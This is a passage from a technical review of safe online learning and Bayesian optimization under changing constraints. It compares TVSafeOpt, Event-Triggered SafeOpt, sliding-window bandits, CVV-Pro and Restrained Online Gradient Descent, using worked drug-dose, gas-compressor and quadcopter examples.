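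The second experiment simulates a gas station with three compressors in parallel. The learner chooses from 216,000 combinations of gas flows through the compressors to minimise power consumption. Seven constraints keep each compressor within its operating range and the total flow above a level that depends on demand. Demand, operating conditions and wear change over time. Li and colleagues compare TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt and with an optimiser that replaces the operating limits with straight lines.

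| TVSafeOpt compared with | SafeOpt | Straight-line optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe decisions in the safe sets | 73.9% fewer | 97.6% fewer |
| Share of the true safe region covered | 40.0% less | 61.4% less |
| Cumulative regret | 74.9% more | 208.1% more |

Li and colleagues conclude that TVSafeOpt ensures safety in this case study, but a 73.9 per cent reduction in unsafe decisions still leaves about a quarter as many as SafeOpt had. According to the theorem, there should be none, with high probability. The figures count every decision that the algorithm considered safe, including those it never played, so they don't show how often the station would have broken a constraint. Li and colleagues list the kernels and noise levels for both experiments, but no Lipschitz constants or norm bound.

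### When no action passes the test

TVSafeOpt stops if the safe set becomes empty, either because no safe action exists or because the intervals are too wide to certify one. Stopping may be acceptable for a series of laboratory trials, but a quadcopter in flight has to take some action in the next round. The theorem covers only actions in the safe set, so it gives no guarantee for that action.

Noise makes this more likely. In the drug example, a dose works only if it is within 0.1 of a moving target. If the learner knows the target only to within 0.12, the margin from the averaging example, no dose is certain to work, even though every round has a dose with slack of 0.1.

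Whenever the safe set is empty, the learner could take a fallback action that is safe in every round, such as a dose of 0, and rebuild the set from there. This requires more prior knowledge than TVSafeOpt assumes, since TVSafeOpt's initial actions only have to be safe at the start.

### Restarting from a backup when something changes

*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) assumes a backup controller that works in every condition the system may encounter. Its algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), needs no cap on drift, but it is meant for abrupt, infrequent changes with a minimum time between them. ETSO runs SafeOpt as if nothing changed and compares each new reading with the model's prediction. If the difference exceeds a threshold, ETSO discards the old data, returns to the backup controller and starts exploring again.

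The safety proof assumes that ETSO detects every relevant change and that the controller in use when the change occurs doesn't cause a failure under the new conditions. The second assumption excludes sudden drops like the earlier one from 0.6 to 0.4, where the current dose is too high before any reading can reveal the change.

The threshold has to balance missed changes against false alarms. In the dose example, after 100 readings with noise of 0.1, the theoretical formula gives a threshold of about 0.60. A drop of 0.2 then triggers a reset only if noise adds another 0.4, or four standard deviations. Holzapfel and colleagues note that the theoretical threshold may miss changes, and in practice they use a lower one, about 0.18 here. The lower threshold has about a 59 per cent chance of detecting the drop at once, but it also triggers a reset in about 8 per cent of rounds when nothing has changed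 (calculated here, with a failure probability of 0.01).

Slow drift is even harder for a trigger to detect, because each reading differs only slightly from the prediction. Li and colleagues criticise the method because its trigger may not fire reliably during changes.

Holzapfel and colleagues tested ETSO on a small quadcopter, tuning four settings of its position controller. In simulation, they reduced the gains of a second controller, which keeps the aircraft level, to 65 per cent of their original values partway through. A version of SafeOpt that kept exploring throughout crashed in all 50 runs. ETSO never crashed, and neither did a version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring before the change.

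On the real quadcopter, with the gains reduced to 40 per cent, each version of SafeOpt crashed twice in ten runs and ETSO did not crash. This is weak evidence by itself, because a method that crashes in one run out of five has about an 11 per cent chance of completing ten runs without a crash. When a change in the flight path had little effect on performance, ETSO did not reset and performed as well as SafeOpt.

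Hardware tests of safe learning under changing conditions appear to be rare. Stenger and colleagues' discussion of time-varying problems gives two examples that also address safety, ETSO and a method by König and colleagues. The second method uses a kernel over time to tune a rotating drive whose damping drifts steadily, and König and colleagues tested it under that drift in simulation.

### Sliding windows that limit only total violation

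A learner that is allowed to break the constraint sometimes needs neither a backup nor a known safe action. Guo, Zhu and Liu (2022), in *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints*, fit a Gaussian process to only the last W readings and choose the action that maximizes estimated reward minus a penalty. The penalty resembles the one in Sinha and Vaze's method, but uses an estimate of the constraint.

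Their constraint estimate is the lower end of the confidence interval. Low values are safe in their notation, so the estimate is optimistic, although they call it pessimistic. An action therefore incurs no penalty if it might be safe. The learner in effect works with the optimistic set, so we should expect some breaches.

Guo and colleagues use a variation budget P instead of a drift cap. The budget limits the total change over the run, measured in the function norm. With a window of order √(T/P), they prove that dynamic regret and total violation are both of order P^{1/4}T^{3/4}, ignoring kernel-dependent factors. Safe rounds do not offset violations in this total. With P = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the window is about 100 readings and the bound on total violation is about 1,000, or 0.1 per round (calculated here).

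If the constraint can change by a fixed amount δ in every round, measured in the same norm, P can be as large as δT and the bound becomes δ^{1/4}T, which is linear in T. The window also depends on P, although Guo and colleagues point to a general technique for learning when P is unknown. In their experiment, the functions changed abruptly after rounds 100 and 300 of a 500-round run. The sliding-window method had the lowest regret and total violation of the methods they compared, including one that periodically restarts.

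## Constraints that settle down or only loosen

A constant cap on drift lets the constraint tighten by the same amount in every round, however long the run lasts. But the changes may instead shrink over time, or the constraint may only ever loosen, as when a patient gradually gets used to a drug. If the constraint only loosens, that is enough for safety in every round. If the changes shrink, a learner that observes the whole constraint can stay safe in every round with little loss in performance, but the algorithm published for this case receives much less information and allows small breaches.

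### Changes that shrink like 1/t

Kolev, Martius and Muehlebach (2023), in *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints*, let an adversary choose the losses and several convex constraints, subject to two rules:

- In round t, no constraint value may change by more than a constant divided by t, at any action.
- Suppose an action x_s breaks a constraint or only just meets it. Cut the space through x_s at right angles to the constraint's gradient. Every later feasible set must lie on the side of the cut where the constraint value falls.

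Under the first rule, the constraint slows down but may never settle. If a dose limit may move by up to 1/t in round t, the most it can move in total over t rounds is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is about ln t + 0.58. This total is 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million, and it grows without limit. The dose limit can move by 0.2 between rounds 1,000 and 1,221, and by another 0.2 between rounds 1,000,000 and 1,221,000.

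A running average changes at this pace automatically. If g_t is the average of t constraints, one from each round so far, the newest constraint has a weight of 1/t. For example, if the average dose limit after 99 rounds is 0.6 and the next day's limit is 0.2, the average falls by 0.004. Kolev and colleagues prove that such averages satisfy the first rule, but the second must still be assumed. As with independently drawn constraints, a dose that satisfies the average may still exceed the limit on a given day.

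In the dose example, the second rule, about cuts, means that once a dose has proved too high, no later limit may be above that dose. The rule is needed because the benchmark is the best fixed action that satisfies the last round's constraint, and that action need not have been feasible earlier. Suppose the dose limit is 0.4 for the first half of the run and then rises by 0.5/t per round, reaching about 0.75. The benchmark gives 0.75 throughout, so even a learner that always gives exactly the current limit has a regret of T/4 (worked out here). The second rule excludes this path if the learner gave a dose slightly above 0.4 in the first half.

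### Velocity projection

The algorithm, Constraint Violation Velocity Projection (CVV-Pro), treats each update as a velocity multiplied by a step size. In each round it does the following (the signs are adapted to g ≤ 0 meaning safe):

1. It plays x_t and receives the gradient of the loss there. It also receives the value and gradient of each constraint that x_t breaks or only just meets, but nothing about the others.
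2. For each constraint i in this group, it requires the velocity v to satisfy ∇g_i(x_t)·v ≤ −αg_i(x_t). The larger the breach, the faster the constraint value has to fall.
3. Among the velocities that meet these requirements, it picks the one closest to −∇f_t(x_t), the direction in which the loss falls fastest.
4. It moves to x_{t+1} = x_t + η_t v_t, with η_t = 1/(α√(t + 15)).

The constant α is L_f/R, where L_f is the steepest slope of any loss and R is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains all feasible sets. An extra constraint pulls the actions back if they leave this ball. When x_t violates no constraint, the update is an ordinary unconstrained gradient step. The projection in step 3 involves only a few linear conditions, so it is easier than finding the nearest point of a complicated feasible set.

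The regret is at most 246·L_f·R·√T. The proof treats v_t as the plain gradient direction plus a correction. The correction never pushes the learner away from any action on the permitted side of the cut through x_t. Under the second rule, the benchmark is on that side of every cut, so the usual analysis of gradient descent still applies.

In round t, the breach is at most c/√t for a constant c. If the learner has already broken a constraint, the next step removes a fraction 1/√(t + 15) of the breach, while curvature and the constraint's own movement add at most a constant divided by t. These two effects balance when the breach is of order 1/√t. If the constraint could instead move by a fixed δ every round, they would balance at a breach of about δ√t, which grows with time (this report's derivation).

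Each breach has its own bound, so slack in other rounds can't offset it. The bounds add up to at most 2c√T, the usual order for cumulative violation, and they also rule out a large breach late in the run. But the constant is large. In the dose example, with L_f = R = 1, the bound on the excess dose is 265/√(t + 15), which stays above 1, the highest possible dose, for the first 70,000 rounds.

### Why small breaches are part of the method

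Hamoud and colleagues point out that CVV-Pro can't guarantee safety, because a bound that tends to zero still allows a breach in every round. In the dose example, that is almost what happens (figures calculated here). With a fixed limit of 0.6, the loss 1 − x and a starting dose of 0, the first four doses are 0, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.73. The learner hears nothing about the limit until the fourth dose exceeds it by 0.13. From then on, each step removes only part of the excess:

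| Round | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.004 |
| 100 | About 0.0000001 |

Every dose from round 4 onwards is too high, although the excess soon becomes negligible. The same holds for a fixed convex constraint. When reducing the loss would mean crossing the limit, the learner picks a velocity that only just meets the requirement in step 2. Because the constraint is convex, at least a fraction 1 − 1/√(t + 15) of the breach remains after the step, so the learner approaches the limit from the unsafe side.

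With the same information, even a better algorithm would risk a breach whenever it tried an action not already known to be safe. Suppose the learner knows that a dose of 0.2 is safe and that the limit is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. While it stays below the limit, it never finds out how much slack it has, so any increase above 0.2 could be too large. A learner that must be certain of safety therefore stays at 0.2 forever, and loses 0.4 per round if the limit is 0.6 (worked out here). Readings of the constraint at safe actions can let a learner move beyond its starting point safely, as in the 2025 method of Hutchinson and Alizadeh for a fixed constraint.

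If the learner saw the whole constraint after each round and the changes slowed over time, it could stay safe while giving up little of the dose. When the limit changes by at most 0.1/t in round t, the learner could give the last limit minus 0.1/t. Every dose after the first would be safe, and if the limit never moved, the margins would add up to about 1.3 over a million rounds (calculated here). This is Hamoud and colleagues' Algorithm 1 with a cap that shrinks over time. They describe their assumption as similar to Kolev and colleagues' but more general. However, a constant cap would have to be at least 0.05 to cover the change allowed in round 2, and the margins would then add up to about 50,000 over the same million rounds.

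### Two-player games with shared resources

Kolev and colleagues tested CVV-Pro on random games in which a learner and an opponent each spread their play over 100 options. The learner tried to minimise a payoff that the opponent tried to maximise, and their combined use of each of ten resources had to stay within a limit. The opponent's strategy was 80 per cent best response to the learner's current choice and 20 per cent random. The learner's constraint in each round used the opponent's average play so far, so it was a running average of the kind described above.

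Over 4,000 rounds and five random games, regret grew roughly like √T and the largest breach shrank roughly like 1/√T, matching the theory. The average strategies of both players also converged.

A larger version, with 1,000 options, 100 resource limits and 2,000 rounds, compared CVV-Pro with online gradient descent, which projects onto the full feasible set. CVV-Pro had lower regret and took an average of 0.11 seconds per projection, against 0.18 for gradient descent. The share of limits that CVV-Pro violated rose to 57 per cent in the first four rounds, then fell quickly and levelled off at 20 per cent. It would produce this pattern if it approached the limits from the unsafe side, because its breaches would shrink without disappearing.

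### Feasible sets that only grow

In *Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback*, Hutchinson and Alizadeh first treat a fixed constraint and then one whose feasible set may grow from round to round but never shrinks. Their guarantee for growing sets uses the following assumptions:

- The losses are convex with slope at most L_f, and the action set is convex with diameter D.
- The action 0 satisfies every constraint, though it needs no slack.
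- Each constraint has curvature between M and L, where M is positive, so it is strongly convex. The learner knows both numbers, and κ denotes the ratio L/M.
- After playing x_t, the learner receives the exact value and gradient at x_t of the next round's constraint, g_{t+1}.

The curvature bounds turn one reading into a range of possible constraints. In the dose example, the constraint x − b has no curvature, so take x² − b² ≤ 0 instead, which gives the same limit. Its true curvature is 2, but suppose the learner knows only that it lies between 1 and 4. With a limit of 0.6, a reading at a dose of 0 has the value −0.36 and slope 0. The optimistic set uses the lowest possible curvature and the pessimistic set the highest (figures calculated here):

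| Dose at which the learner takes the reading | Pessimistic limit | Optimistic limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.424 | 0.849 |
| 0.424 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| 0.580 | 0.5997 | 0.6002 |

The range narrows very quickly near the limit because curvature matters little over short distances. Without a positive M, the optimistic set could extend far beyond the true one. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024), a follow-up for fixed constraints that uses function values without gradients, also relies on strong convexity to keep regret low. This assumption excludes many practical limits. In two or more dimensions, the feasible set of a strongly convex constraint always has a curved boundary, so it can't represent a straight edge such as a budget.

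The algorithm, Restrained Online Gradient Descent (ROGD), keeps an optimistic action x̃_t alongside the action x_t that it plays. It takes a gradient step from x̃_t and projects the result onto the optimistic set to obtain x̃_{t+1}. It then moves the played action from x_t towards x̃_{t+1} as far as possible without leaving the pessimistic set.

Safety follows by induction:

1. The first action is 0, which is safe by assumption.
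2. If x_t is safe in round t, it is also safe in round t + 1 because the feasible set has not shrunk.
3. So x_t itself lies in the new pessimistic set, and the learner can always stay where it is.
4. If the learner moves, it remains in the pessimistic set, which lies inside the feasible set for round t + 1.

### Regret with growing sets

The played action can always move at least 1/κ of the way to the optimistic action, because shortening the step by this factor offsets the higher curvature in the pessimistic set. The two actions therefore stay within (κ − 1)ηL_f of each other, where η is the step size. For a fixed constraint, this gives static regret of at most κDL_f√T, κ times the bound for a known constraint.

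With growing sets, Hutchinson and Alizadeh bound dynamic regret using the path length of the benchmark:

P_T = ‖x_1* − x_2*‖ + … + ‖x_{T−1}* − x_T*‖,

where x_t* is the best feasible action in round t. The bound is

(κ − ½)L_f²ηT + D²/η + DP_T/η.

With η = √((P_T + 1)/T), it is of order √(T(P_T + 1)). The learner must know P_T in advance to set this η. That is easy for the loss 1 − x, where P_T is at most 1 because the best dose equals the limit, which can only rise and never exceeds 1. If the losses also change, the best action can move back and forth inside the feasible set, and P_T may grow in proportion to T.

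Hutchinson and Alizadeh leave open whether the learner needs growing sets, a preview of the next constraint or advance knowledge of P_T. Their proof appears to work without the preview, by the following argument, which was worked out for this report. If the learner receives g_t at x_t instead of g_{t+1}, its next action satisfies g_t and is therefore also safe in round t + 1, because the feasible sets only grow. The optimistic set still contains the feasible set for round t. This is enough for the comparison with x_t*, so the regret bound is unchanged.

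### A limit that rises and a limit that falls

Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds and the dose limit changes once, after round 100, either rising from 0.4 to 0.6 or falling from 0.6 to 0.4. The version of the 1/t rule that Kolev and colleagues use in their theorem would allow either change, since its limit at that point is 0.84.

| Guarantee | Limit rises | Limit falls |
|---|---|---|
| CVV-Pro, breach of at most c/√t | Holds | Holds |
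| CVV-Pro, regret of order √T | Not covered | Holds |
| ROGD, safety in every round | Holds | Fails |
| ROGD, regret of order √(T(P_T + 1)) | Holds | Not covered |

(All figures below were calculated for this report, again with the loss 1 − x.)

When the limit rises, ROGD without the preview gives doses of 0.4 or less for 101 rounds and then climbs to 0.6 in about six more. All its doses are safe, and its dynamic regret is about 3, against a bound of 156. CVV-Pro exceeds the old limit by 0.09 in round 3 and the new one by 0.08 in round 104. Its regret bound doesn't apply because doses just above 0.4 have already proved too high, so the second rule forbids a limit of 0.6.

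When the limit falls from 0.6 to 0.4, CVV-Pro still gives a dose of 0.6 in round 101, an excess of 0.2. The excess takes another 33 rounds to drop below 0.01. The theorem's bound for round 101 is about 25, so the guarantee holds but is uninformative. Compared with giving a dose of 0.4 in every round, CVV-Pro's regret is about −22, mostly because it gave more than 0.4 while the limit was still 0.6.

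Without the preview, ROGD also gives about 0.6 in round 101. With the preview, it learns that 0.6 will be too high before it chooses the dose, but its pessimistic set is then empty, because at the highest possible curvature the constraint value would be at least 0.02 at every dose. The algorithm therefore has no next step. The learner could still return to a dose of 0, which the assumptions make safe in every round, and start increasing it again.
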